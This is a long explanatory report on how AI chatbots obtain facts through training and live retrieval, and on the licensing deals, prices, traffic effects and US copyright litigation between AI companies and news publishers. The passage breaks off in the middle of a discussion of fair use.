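# AI content licensing and control over what AI systems treat as true

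## How a chatbot comes by its facts

In AI content licensing, companies that build AI systems pay publishers for the right to use their articles, books or data. Licences cover only part of the text these companies use. The companies also copy a great deal from the open web without paying, and some publishers refuse them access altogether. Both the paid and unpaid text is used in chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people now ask about medicines, prices, history and the news. So licensing bears on who controls what these systems treat as true.

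A chatbot treats a claim as true when it states the claim in an answer without doubt or qualification. It does this when it writes "The council approved the tram line on Thursday", but not when it writes "The local paper reports that the council approved the line, but the city's website shows no vote". Adding a link after the sentence doesn't change what it asserts. Anyone can apply this definition by reading the answer. It does not address whether the system has beliefs, and a claim that meets it may be false.

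### How many people ask

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced more than 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI Mode, a version of Google's search engine that replies in prose, had over 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Adding these figures together would be a mistake because OpenAI's is weekly, the other two are monthly, and the same person can be counted in all three.

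The analytics firm Comscore, as reported by Rijo, estimated that ChatGPT received 50% of US prompts typed into seven assistants in June 2026, down from 70% in January, while Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error. If these figures are roughly right, two companies answer about four-fifths of those prompts.

News is a small part of this traffic. The best evidence comes from the annual Digital News Report survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents in the 2026 edition used a chatbot for news at least weekly, up from 7% in 2025, though only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and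 Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette noted that news use of chatbots was not rising in the UK and the US.

The survey behind these percentages sampled about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026* (2026), a summary by the survey's German partner. It used online panels, which may somewhat overstate how attached people are to the internet. The German fieldwork took place in January 2026, so the numbers are nearly a year old. On balance, the 10% probably understates how many people get news from AI, because it covers only standalone chatbots and leaves out everyone who reads an AI summary at the top of a page of search results. *AI's got news for you*, from the British think tank IPPR, puts weekly use of AI for finding information of any kind at 24%.

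Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42%), and a third had asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. The Reuters Institute found that across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original article, compared with 19% from search engines. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that, by their own account, a little over two-fifths of these users regularly click through, while more than half mostly take the chatbot's answer without opening the article. Users are also more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17%).

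### One question about yesterday

Suppose a city council voted last night on a new tram line, one local newspaper had a reporter in the room, and a resident asks a chatbot this morning how the vote went.

A language model writes the chatbot's answers, and it gets its first facts from training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers using large amounts of text, so that it can later produce facts without looking them up. From training alone, the model may be able to explain what the council does, how long the city has argued about trams and what the line was supposed to cost, but it has no information about the vote, which happened after its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026 for one of the company's leading models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 with training data that stops in June, according to Anthropic's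 *Claude Fable 5.1*, so the model was about two months behind on its first day. A model can still write a fluent reply to a question about later events, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* tells users that in such cases it "may not have accurate information".

The system therefore needs retrieval to answer a question about last night's vote. It fetches documents when the user asks and gives them to the model to answer from. Engineers also call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An answer engine is a chatbot or search feature that answers in its own words from retrieved pages, usually with links. ChatGPT works as an answer engine whenever it searches the web.

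A chatbot does not always search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and that users can also turn search on themselves. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Web search*, says that the model's output determines by default whether a search takes place, but that programmers building on OpenAI's models can require one. A question about last night will nearly always trigger a search, but a question about who chairs the council might not, and the resident could then get the name of someone who stepped down in May.

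ChatGPT then typically rewrites the question into one or more shorter queries, which the user normally doesn't see, and sends some of them to outside search companies. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and based on the results, the system might send another about a particular drug and a conference. The user's approximate location and information ChatGPT has saved from earlier conversations can also shape the query.

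Google has a similar method, called query fan-out, in which a model generates several related searches at once. In Google's example for website owners, a question about a lawn full of weeds produces separate searches for the best herbicides and for removing weeds without chemicals. Those two searches will return rather different websites, with different views on herbicides. If the model generated only the first search, its answer would lean toward herbicides before it had retrieved any pages.

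The search returns a list of pages, and the model can then open one or look for a phrase within it. The pages may be live or stored copies, and a stored copy could lack a correction that a newspaper posted that morning. OpenAI's search tool also draws on real-time feeds from other companies for sports, weather and finance. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the retrieved text is limited to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), even for models that can take in far more.

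Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which are links to pages meant to support particular passages. For each citation, OpenAI records the page's address, its title and the citation's place in the answer. The company also keeps a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, so a page can influence an answer without being linked. A link also does not guarantee that the page supports the sentence. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises them to open the source and check.

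The resident might have typed the same question into Google and got no AI answer. Google normally puts summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. It switches them off for certain news queries, particularly about breaking stories, and shows a row of articles from news outlets instead. When the Reuters Institute tried British searches about the Iran war, queries about the latest events brought up articles, while broader background questions brought up an AI summary.

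### Two things a publisher can sell or refuse

An AI company can use the newspaper's report on the tram vote both as training text for a future model and as a page to retrieve this morning. A publisher can sell or refuse either use, and the two differ enough that one price or policy rarely suits both.

The clearest difference between retrieval and training is timing. A chatbot can use last night's story in this morning's answer only if the system can retrieve that story, because the news will be old by the time a new model has trained on it. Few pages in a forty-year archive answer today's questions, but a model could learn a great deal from the archive as a whole.

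Retrieval is also far easier to trace than training, because it leaves a record of queries, opened pages and links, even if outsiders see only some of it. An answer drawn from training comes with no such record. The model's numbers carry no source labels, and companies describe their training text in very general terms. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Suppose a model trained on such a mixture correctly states next year that the council approved the tram line. The newspaper would struggle to show whether the model got this from the newspaper's own article, a blogger's paraphrase, an encyclopedia entry that cites the newspaper, or text that another model wrote after reading one of these.

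AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that copy pages for an index, for training or for a live answer. OpenAI runs several. GPTBot collects text that may go into training, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results. A website owner can allow one and block the other by naming them in a small file on the site, and can change that choice later. Blocking the search crawler takes effect in about 24 hours, after which the site no longer appears in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a bare link for navigation. A third program, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a user's question calls for it, and OpenAI says the rules in the site's file may not apply to it.

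Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* introduced a comparable control that lets a site stay out of the AI answers in Google Search, both as a link and as material for the text. The control applies to the whole site and does not stop Google from training models on the site's pages, as PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, pointed out.

A publisher cannot withdraw its work from a trained model as quickly as it can from retrieval. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot today tells OpenAI not to use its pages for future training, but the block does not change a model that has already learned from them. To remove the newspaper's influence, OpenAI would have to modify that model or train another. Meanwhile, the old model stays in service, often for a long time. Anthropic, for example, has said that it will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, more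 than a year after the model's training data ends. A publisher that sells content for retrieval can stop supplying it if the contract allows, but one that sells content for training has in practice handed it over permanently, or at least for the life of the model.

Publishers sometimes overlook that refusing both uses withholds the article but not necessarily the facts in it. If a television station's website repeats the result of the tram vote, the chatbot can find it there and will link to the station instead.

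### Four decisions behind an assertion

The chatbot might flatly tell the resident that the council rejected the tram line when the council had approved it. The mistake could arise at several stages.

The newspaper may have refused access to OpenAI's search crawler, making the only first-hand account unavailable. Publishers, AI companies, legislators and courts settle such questions about what a company may copy. Or the article may have been available, but the search returned an opposition group's press release and a two-year-old column instead. Search results depend on how the system words its queries and how the search provider ranks what it finds. OpenAI says that it ranks by "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information, and that it does not guarantee any site a place.

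The search may also find the article without the model ever receiving the paragraph that matters. Someone has to decide how much text reaches the model and from which sources. In OpenAI's developer tool, the person building the product can choose a low, medium or high amount of search text, and can list up to 100 websites to allow or up to 100 to block. An example in OpenAI's guide, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows five medical sites, including the World Health Organization's, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That may be a sensible rule for a health product, but patients who use the product have no obvious way of knowing that the rule exists.

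The last possibility is that the model had the whole article and still got the vote wrong, or had both the article and the press release and repeated the press release. The developer's training mostly determines whether a model follows the text it is given, falls back on older knowledge, or reports that two sources disagree. At this stage the model can also add or drop a qualifier such as "reportedly", which determines whether the system treats the claim as true.

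When a chatbot answers purely from its training, it does not run a search, but the company made similar choices months earlier when it decided which text to gather and which to keep. IPPR describes AI companies as "making invisible editorial choices", which seems fair for much of this, though publishers, search providers and the programmers who build on the models also make some of these choices.

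Money affects the first decision, because a licence is at minimum permission to copy. Publishers have hoped for more. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, its announcement quoted Louis Dreyfus, the chief executive of *Le Monde*, who expected AI search to become a primary way of getting information and said that the partnership put his newspaper "at the forefront of this shift". But a contract may not make a newspaper easier to find, more likely to reach the model or more likely to be believed. A publisher could sell the right to copy its whole archive and still seldom turn up in a search, while a site with no contract supplies the sentence that the chatbot repeats as fact. Each of the four decisions therefore has to be examined separately, to establish who makes it and whether money changes it.

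## What licensing contracts buy

A contract often settles whether an AI company may copy the newspaper's report on the tram vote. Most such contracts are between one AI company and one publisher, and the parties usually keep the text confidential. Outsiders piece the terms together from press releases, remarks to investors, leaks, and reporters' conversations with people who know the details. This evidence is fairly good on what the parties exchange, weaker on price, and weakest on whether an AI company promises to favour its partners' articles in answers.

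### Inside a bilateral deal

OpenAI's deals are the best documented. *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships*, by Foundation, a marketing agency that sells advice on appearing in AI answers, lists 21 media groups. Of these, the Associated Press signed first, in July 2023, and the Indian Express Group signed most recently, in September 2026.

AP licensed its text archive, which is mainly useful for training. Foundation, an agency, labels all nine deals that OpenAI announced between December 2023 and June 2024 as "licensing". It labels ten of the eleven since August 2024 as "display", meaning that ChatGPT may show summaries or excerpts of the articles. These labels are Foundation's own and rather loose. For example, the "display" deal with Future, the British owner of TechRadar and PC Gamer, also covers model training. But the newer announcements are mostly about what readers will see in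 ChatGPT and much less about what a model will learn.

Privacy law can also make an archive harder to hand over than a publisher expects. GEDI, then the owner of the Italian newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, signed with OpenAI in September 2024. Two months later, Italy's data protection authority warned GEDI that sharing its archives could breach European privacy law. A newspaper may own the copyright in its court reports, but those reports contain other people's personal data. GEDI replied that the project had not launched and that OpenAI had received nothing. Neither side has given an update since.

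A clause granting live access helps an AI system answer questions about recent events, such as last night's vote. The Indian Express deal covers both live and archived articles in seven languages. Some publishers send their material to the AI company instead of just letting it crawl their sites. Google said in January 2025 that AP would supply a real-time feed for Gemini, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). With a feed, the AI company does not have to find the right page or work out which numbers on it are current.

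Display clauses govern how much of an article the chatbot can show. The *Washington Post* deal provides for "summaries, quotes and links", the Guardian deal for "extended summaries", and the Indian deals for summaries or excerpts. Foundation gives no maximum length for any of them, though a length limit would matter more to a publisher than whether the text is called a summary or an excerpt. A two-sentence excerpt on the tram vote might send the resident to the newspaper's site, but a long summary with the vote count, the objections and the construction date would give the resident little reason to visit.

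Nearly all of these deals include credit and a link to the original article. But ChatGPT also links to unlicensed pages, so a publisher doesn't need a contract to get a link. When OpenAI announced its deal with the American news company Axios, it said that ChatGPT search could feature any publication that chose to take part. The contract may buy a better-looking link, with the newspaper's name or logo.

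OpenAI often pays publishers partly in its own products. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* got ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. The Brazilian groups Folha and UOL got it too, along with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and access to its models for building their own products. These products probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, and they are worth that price to a publisher only if it would have bought them anyway. In a more unusual arrangement with Axios, OpenAI paid for four new local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and in February 2026 it funded an expansion to nine more communities. When asked about a council vote in Boulder, ChatGPT may therefore find a report that exists because OpenAI paid for the reporting.

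The Indian Express Group keeps full control over what it publishes, but Foundation lists no corresponding right over ChatGPT's wording. If ChatGPT misreports a licensed article, the newspaper can complain, as anyone can, but the announced terms do not give it the power to correct the answer.

Few deals have a publicly known duration, and those that do run for three to five years. A publisher can change owners in that time. Vox Media signed with OpenAI in 2024 and has since sold its brands, including The Verge and *New York Magazine*, to Lupa Systems and Penske Media. Neither buyer has said whether the OpenAI deal carries over.

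Broad exclusivity seems to be rare. AP has licensed content to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so none of the three can have sole use of everything it produces. News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London, has licensed content to both OpenAI and Meta. A contract could still reserve one dataset or one kind of display for a single buyer without outsiders knowing. In general, though, an AI company that pays for news gets access to it but doesn't prevent competitors from getting it too.

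### The leaked offer of better placement

Publishers would like a contract to make ChatGPT show their work more prominently, and OpenAI once seems to have offered this. In May 2024 the trade magazine Adweek obtained slides in which OpenAI pitched a "Preferred Publisher Program". The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* summarises Adweek's report, which also drew on conversations with four people in the industry. OpenAI would give members money and more prominent display in return for their archives, which it would use for training, and their current articles. Adweek's sources said that access to current articles was the main purpose. The programme was open only to "select, high-quality editorial partners", and The Decoder objected that OpenAI had not explained how it judged quality.

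The money came in two parts. "Guaranteed value" was a licence fee that compensated the publisher for its backlog of articles, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI's Strategy for Publisher Partnerships Unveiled in Leaked Deck*. "Variable value" depended on how many users engaged with the publisher's linked or displayed content, though The Decoder describes it as based on views. The difference between views and engagement matters to a publisher because a reader who gets the answer from an excerpt and moves on counts as a view but perhaps not as an engagement.

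Members would also get "priority placement" and what OpenAI called "richer brand expression". The publishing site GPP lists the formats: a link that shows the publisher's brand when the user hovers over it, a link anchored in the text, and a box with a quotation and a link. OpenAI estimated at the time that about a quarter of users used ChatGPT like a browser, and it expected most to do so eventually.

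OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the slides contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". In The Decoder's account, the spokesperson did not identify the outdated parts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had dropped priority placement, renamed it or never put it into a contract.

The phrase could mean two things. OpenAI might rank a partner's article higher in the search, so that its text reaches the model more often and shapes what the model writes. That could change which claims the chatbot treats as true. Or OpenAI might leave the search alone and give the partner's link a larger box once the answer is written, which would change who gets the credit and the click but not the claims.

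Buttle (2025) reports in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* that by October 2025 ChatGPT was showing big feature boxes for partners on certain questions. Buttle, who runs a consultancy for publishers, treats this prominence as part of what the deals buy. Evidence that the deals also improve ranking would have to come from counting citations.

OpenAI's record on pay that rises with use has been mixed since then. Press Gazette reported that when publishers asked Varun Shetty of OpenAI in June 2026 whether the company would share revenue from the advertisements it was testing in ChatGPT, Shetty answered "Not at this point". Individual contracts could still include a variable fee, but publishers have no general claim to revenue from advertisements shown beside answers that use their reporting.

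### What AI companies pay

The best-known prices all come from press reports, and the companies have not publicly confirmed any of them. The largest is for News Corp's deal with OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's payments could exceed $250 million over five years, in cash and credits for OpenAI's technology. In March 2026 the newspaper reported a three-year deal between News Corp and Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

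*The New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, but it licenses its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). OpenAI's Indian deals are far smaller. Its agreement with Bennett, Coleman and Co., which publishes *The Times of India*, could be worth around $5 million a year, and the one with the Indian Express Group $3 million. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) attributes both figures to the Indian trade site exchange4media.

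| Buyer and seller | Reported price per year | Reported length | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | about $50 million on average, partly in credits | five years | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Meta and News Corp | up to $50 million | three years | *The Wall Street Journal*, via Davies |
| Amazon and *The New York Times* | $20–25 million | "multiyear" | press reports, via CJR |
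| OpenAI and Bennett, Coleman | about $5 million | not public | exchange4media, via Tobitt |
| OpenAI and Indian Express Group | about $3 million | not public | exchange4media, via Tobitt |

These numbers are hard to compare. News Corp could earn much less than the $50 million maximum if part of the fee depends on use. The OpenAI total includes credits. News Corp licenses newspapers in three countries, while the *Times* licenses one newspaper and its sister products.

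Even so, price does not follow readership alone. *The Times of India* is India's largest English-language daily, but its publisher reportedly gets about a tenth of what OpenAI pays News Corp. The Indian papers may be less useful to ChatGPT's paying customers, or OpenAI may have paid more in 2024, when it had few partners and wanted famous ones. Bargaining power probably matters too. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), an essay on the economics of these deals, observes that AI companies tend to sign with big brands and with the publishers most able to sue. If that is right, AI companies pay partly to avoid or end lawsuits, as OpenAI openly did in the agreement that ended Folha's lawsuit.

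OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp averages about $50 million a year. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so the deal works out to about four cents per user per year for the journalism of *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, the *New York Post* and News Corp's Australian papers combined.

The four-cent figure is low partly because it counts every user, and most of them rarely ask about anything News Corp has covered. If one in ten did, the price would be about 42 cents for each person who did. The figure also divides a price agreed in 2024 by the number of users in 2026. ChatGPT had far fewer users in 2024, so the cost per user has fallen without anyone renegotiating. News Corp is also only one of 21 groups that OpenAI pays. An average over users doesn't show how many answers drew on a News Corp article, or how often OpenAI could have got the same fact free from another site.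 That frequency would set the value of a licence in a negotiation, and it isn't public.

A publisher can depend on AI companies for little of its revenue but a noticeable share of its profit. News Corp reported revenue of $2.28 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, according to Ehsan. If OpenAI and Meta each paid it $50 million a year, it would receive $25 million a quarter, or about 1.1% of revenue. Most of that would be profit because the articles already exist. Before tax and legal costs, the $25 million would equal nearly 12% of the quarter's net income of $215 million.

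Companies rarely report AI licensing income separately. Davies reports that People Inc., which publishes *People* and Investopedia, had $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Because Apple News is a news app unrelated to model training, the figure is only an upper limit on what People Inc. earned from AI licences that quarter, and the real amount could be much lower.

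### From archives to payment per answer

AI companies increasingly want today's pages more than old ones. TollBit (2025), a company that helps websites detect AI crawlers and charge them, found nearly five live fetches for each visit by a training crawler on national news sites in the second quarter of 2025. From that quarter to the fourth, training crawls across TollBit's sites fell by around 15% and live fetches rose by around 33%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. TollBit profits if publishers think their live pages are valuable, and its customers are not a random sample of websites, but the shift toward live fetches is consistent with the contracts.

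A one-off fee suits an archive, which the buyer copies once. Payment for live access can depend on some measure of use, but a flat fee is simplest. The chief innovation officer of People Inc. described its agreement with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". The publisher knows its income in advance, but earns nothing extra if Meta's assistant becomes popular and uses its articles much more often.

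Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace pays publishers when AI products use their content. CJR reported in December 2025 that AP, People Inc. and USA Today Co. were among the launch partners and that Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer. Digiday's *Publishers rate Big Tech’s AI licensing deals*, a survey of eight publishers that month, gave Microsoft the top score, 8 out of 10, largely because it was willing to work with its partners. The marketplace then had only eight partners, and several publishers outside it told Digiday that Microsoft had not answered their messages. Microsoft has since signed its first news deal in the Asia-Pacific region, with Australia's Nine Entertainment.

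Amazon licenses content for specific products. Some deals supply its voice assistant, Alexa+, and others supply its shopping assistant, Rufus. Amazon says that more than 200 outlets supply Alexa+, but the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s tracker listed only 13 Amazon partners from public sources at the end of 2025, which shows that much of this market is not publicly documented. Digiday suggests that the arrangement suits publishers such as *The New York Times*, which can earn money from Amazon without supplying a search product that competes with its own website.

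Smaller AI companies have tied payments to their own revenue. Perplexity, which makes an answer engine, set aside $42.5 million in October 2025 and divides it among publishers based on visits through its Comet browser, appearances in Comet's search results, and use by Comet's agent in carrying out tasks. ProRata, a start-up with its own search engine, pays publishers half of its advertising revenue, divided according to how often each publisher's content is used in an answer. Publishers told Digiday that ProRata's formula was fair but its payments were minimal. ProRata has a small audience, so it has little advertising revenue to share.

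What a contract counts can greatly change a publisher's income, because AI companies store copies of pages and reuse them. TollBit tested this with web pages that showed a code that changed every second, so a chatbot that reported an old code had read a stored copy. In more than 500 prompts from several accounts, ChatGPT kept a page for about 30 minutes and reused it for everyone who asked. Gemini kept its copy for about 15 minutes and reused it only for the same user. Claude was still giving the original code when the test ended after 16 days. The companies have since replaced the models that TollBit tested, so the exact times may have changed.

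Suppose the newspaper charges one cent each time a crawler loads its tram story. If ChatGPT keeps each copy for half an hour and uses it for all users, it would need to load the page at most 48 times a day. The newspaper would then earn at most 48 cents a day, even if 10,000 people asked about the vote. If it charged one cent per answer instead, it would earn $100. In July 2026 Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, moved from charging AI companies for each crawl toward paying publishers when an answer uses their content, according to PPC Land (2026).

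Payment per answer is hard for publishers to verify because only the AI company can see the answers. A publisher can check a bill for crawls against its website's logs, which record each time a crawler loads a page, but it cannot check whether its article shaped an answer. Metered prices also give the AI company a reason to prefer a free source that carries the same fact, whereas under a flat fee, using the licensed article again costs nothing extra. A contract that looks fairer to the publisher could therefore discourage the company from using its work, though nobody has shown that any answer engine picks sources by price.

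### The deals of late 2026

Anthropic had long declined to pay news publishers. In August 2026, media executives were still saying that the company considered its use of their content fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Just before the US midterm elections on November 3, it signed a deal with AP. Adweek broke the story, citing two unnamed people. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, AP did not comment on the record, and neither disclosed the deal's price or duration.

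Accounts of what Anthropic bought differ. Ehsan writes that Claude gave users up-to-the-minute polling data on election night, with credit to AP, and points out that Adweek's report did not mention election results, race calls or the archive. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the same Adweek report, says that the deal covered live election results. Vote counts would be a more natural purchase from AP on an election night, but both accounts rely on the same source, so comparing them doesn't show which is right. Either way, Anthropic paid for numbers that lose most of their value within days and would be nearly useless as training text, so the deal looks like a purchase for retrieval. It is unknown whether Anthropic also means to pay for ordinary articles.

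Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, has signed a multi-year deal with Meta, but the companies had not announced it when Davies reported it on November 30, 2026. The evidence again comes from two unnamed people, who said that Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, had disclosed the deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 staff. An audience that large makes the deal's existence credible. Its price and clauses are unknown.

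The timing suggests that Meta may value Condé Nast more for shopping than for news. In December 2025, Meta had signed seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, to supply its Llama models. By November 2026 it was taking Muse, its personal assistant, into new countries, with shops such as Marks & Spencer as partners in Britain. Buttle told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. A review of winter coats is worth more to Meta if its assistant can also sell the coat.

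On November 2, 2026, Tobitt listed Google's latest deals, which are with CNN and Reach, the British owner of the *Daily Mirror*. But a deal with Google can be modest. When Google announced a programme with publishers in late 2025, it avoided calling the agreements licences, Digiday reported. It presented them as updates that added some AI features to existing contracts for Google News Showcase, through which it already paid publishers for news. Some in the industry called this "deal theater". The CNN and Reach deals therefore show that Google is willing to pay some publishers, but it is unclear whether it is paying to use their articles in AI answers.

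Publishers are now selective about which AI companies they license to. CNN, for example, has contracts with Meta and Google but is suing Perplexity for copying its articles. A publisher's deals with some AI companies do not necessarily mean that it accepts AI companies' use of its work in general.

### What publishers get besides money

Clicks are the benefit that outsiders can measure best. In 2025, publishers with OpenAI deals had a click-through rate from ChatGPT almost seven times that of publishers without them, according to Buttle, citing TollBit. In the first quarter, sites with deals had a rate of 8.8%, about the same as the average for Google's top ten links. By the last quarter their rate had dropped to 1.33%, Digiday reports. The rate for sites without deals also fell, from 0.8% in the second quarter to 0.27% in the fourth, according to TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping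 Your Site* (2026).

At the end of 2025, licensed sites still got clicks at about five times the rate of unlicensed ones (1.33% against 0.27%), only moderately below the earlier sevenfold advantage. But the click rate for licensed sites had fallen from 8.8%, so a thousand uses of a publisher's pages brought 13 visitors instead of 88, compared with about 3 for a site without a deal. Brookings' conclusion that the "deal premium" had "essentially evaporated" is therefore only half right. Ten extra visitors per thousand uses is a real advantage, but hardly a reason to sign a contract.

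TollBit's "click-through rate" also probably differs from the usual measure in search. Google divides clicks by the number of times a link is shown. TollBit works from website logs, which cannot record how often ChatGPT displays a link. Its report equates a rate just under 1% with one visitor for every 135 live fetches, or 0.74%, so the measure appears to be visits divided by fetches. If so, the rate could fall because people click less or because the chatbot loads more pages for the same number of clicks.

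ChatGPT also fetched its partners' pages 10% more often per page than other publishers' pages in the first quarter of 2025, and 88% more often in the second. That change alone would have cut the partners' relative click-through advantage by about two-fifths, even if readers' habits had stayed the same. Part of the apparent fall in the value of a deal may therefore reflect ChatGPT's heavier use of the licensed articles.

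Another explanation for the early drop, from TollBit, is that more publishers had to share the prominent positions as OpenAI signed new ones. This could account for the second quarter, when the most recent partners, including the Guardian and the *Washington Post*, may have begun appearing in those positions. It fits the rest of the year poorly, because OpenAI announced no new publisher deals between April 2025 and May 2026. A change in how ChatGPT displayed links, or in how readers used them, seems at least as likely.

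The comparison also does not prove that a contract causes clicks. OpenAI chose large, familiar outlets as partners, and readers may be more willing to click on a name they know. A better test would follow the same newspaper before and after it signed, alongside similar papers that did not sign. The deals plausibly have some effect, since the large boxes with logos that Buttle describes should attract more clicks than small links. It is unknown how much of the fivefold gap comes from the box and how much from the fame of the brand.

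The traffic is tiny in absolute terms either way. In late 2025, AI applications supplied about 0.12% of the visits that came to TollBit's publishers from other sites, while Google supplied about 80%. At that rate, a newspaper that gets a million visits a month from other sites would get about 1,200 of them from AI applications. Some partners have done better, and several told Buttle privately that their visits from ChatGPT were growing. But the figures support what Shetty told publishers in June 2026, as Press Gazette reported, that traffic was not the "core value" of appearing in ChatGPT's search.

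## What the law lets AI companies take without a contract

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. With or without a contract, a newspaper can't stop a chatbot from telling people how a council voted, as long as the chatbot uses its own words.

Suppose the newspaper's report on the tram began, "After four hours of shouting and one broken chair, the council voted 31 to 24 on Thursday to send the number 9 tram across the river, ending a quarrel older than most people in the room." A chatbot may freely tell the resident that the council approved the line on Thursday by 31 votes to 24, that the tram will cross the river, that the meeting lasted four hours and that a chair was broken. The newspaper owns only the way it reported these facts, which includes the particular words, their order and the remark about the quarrel. It is less clear whether a chatbot may paraphrase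 that remark as "settling a row that began before most of those present were born." Nobody would sue over one borrowed remark, but a summary that paraphrased the whole report this closely, paragraph by paragraph, could infringe the newspaper's copyright even if few of the words matched.

The US Supreme Court stated the rule most firmly in *Feist* (1991), when it ruled for a publisher that had copied names and numbers out of a telephone directory. The court wrote that copyright encourages others to "build freely upon the ideas and information" in a work. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes this passage. The court made an exception for fresh news in 1918, when it stopped a rival agency from selling rewritten Associated Press bulletins, but judges have since narrowed this "hot news" rule so far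 that publishers rarely rely on it.

A licence therefore can't make OpenAI the owner of the fact that the council approved the tram, or keep that fact from OpenAI's competitors. It can give OpenAI access to paywalled articles, delivery within minutes through a feed, and protection from lawsuits over copying. The US Department of Justice argues that training needs no licence, but accepts that developers may still want to pay for real-time, paywalled and proprietary material.

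Lawsuits arise because a computer, unlike a human reader, can't get the facts from an article without first copying the words. A crawler copies the whole page, whether the company wants it for training or to answer a question that day. Even if the answer contains only facts, which are free to use, the company has already copied the entire article at least once, and the legal question is whether it needed permission for that copy.

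### The New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The biggest American dispute over this copying is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were combined before Stein in April 2025, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The news plaintiffs also include the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. Together they assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

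Even a small chance of losing billions of dollars can make a licence worth paying for. US law normally lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 for each work infringed, without proving any loss. For 10.8 million works, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, or about 160 years of OpenAI's reported payments to News Corp. The real exposure is probably much smaller, since OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles and argues that damages should not be counted per article.

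On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts aren't in dispute. On November 6 he allowed 56 briefs from outsiders. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, the investigative newsroom ProPublica and the trade group News/Media Alliance backed the publishers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures backed OpenAI and Microsoft, as did Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely. The number of briefs on each side is little help in predicting who will win. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that support fair use, including one by the law professor Matthew Sag, who formally supports neither party.

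Stein had not ruled when Hendrix wrote on November 11, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

Stein has to apply the fair use doctrine. Congress wrote four factors into the Copyright Act: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Judges weigh all four together and assess each use of a work separately, so Stein could find that OpenAI was free to train on the tram report but not to retrieve it.

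### Training and the four factors

The purpose of the use is often the most important factor. Judges call a use "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The US Department of Justice argues that training easily qualifies, because OpenAI copies articles to teach a model statistical patterns in language, while the *Times* writes them to inform readers.

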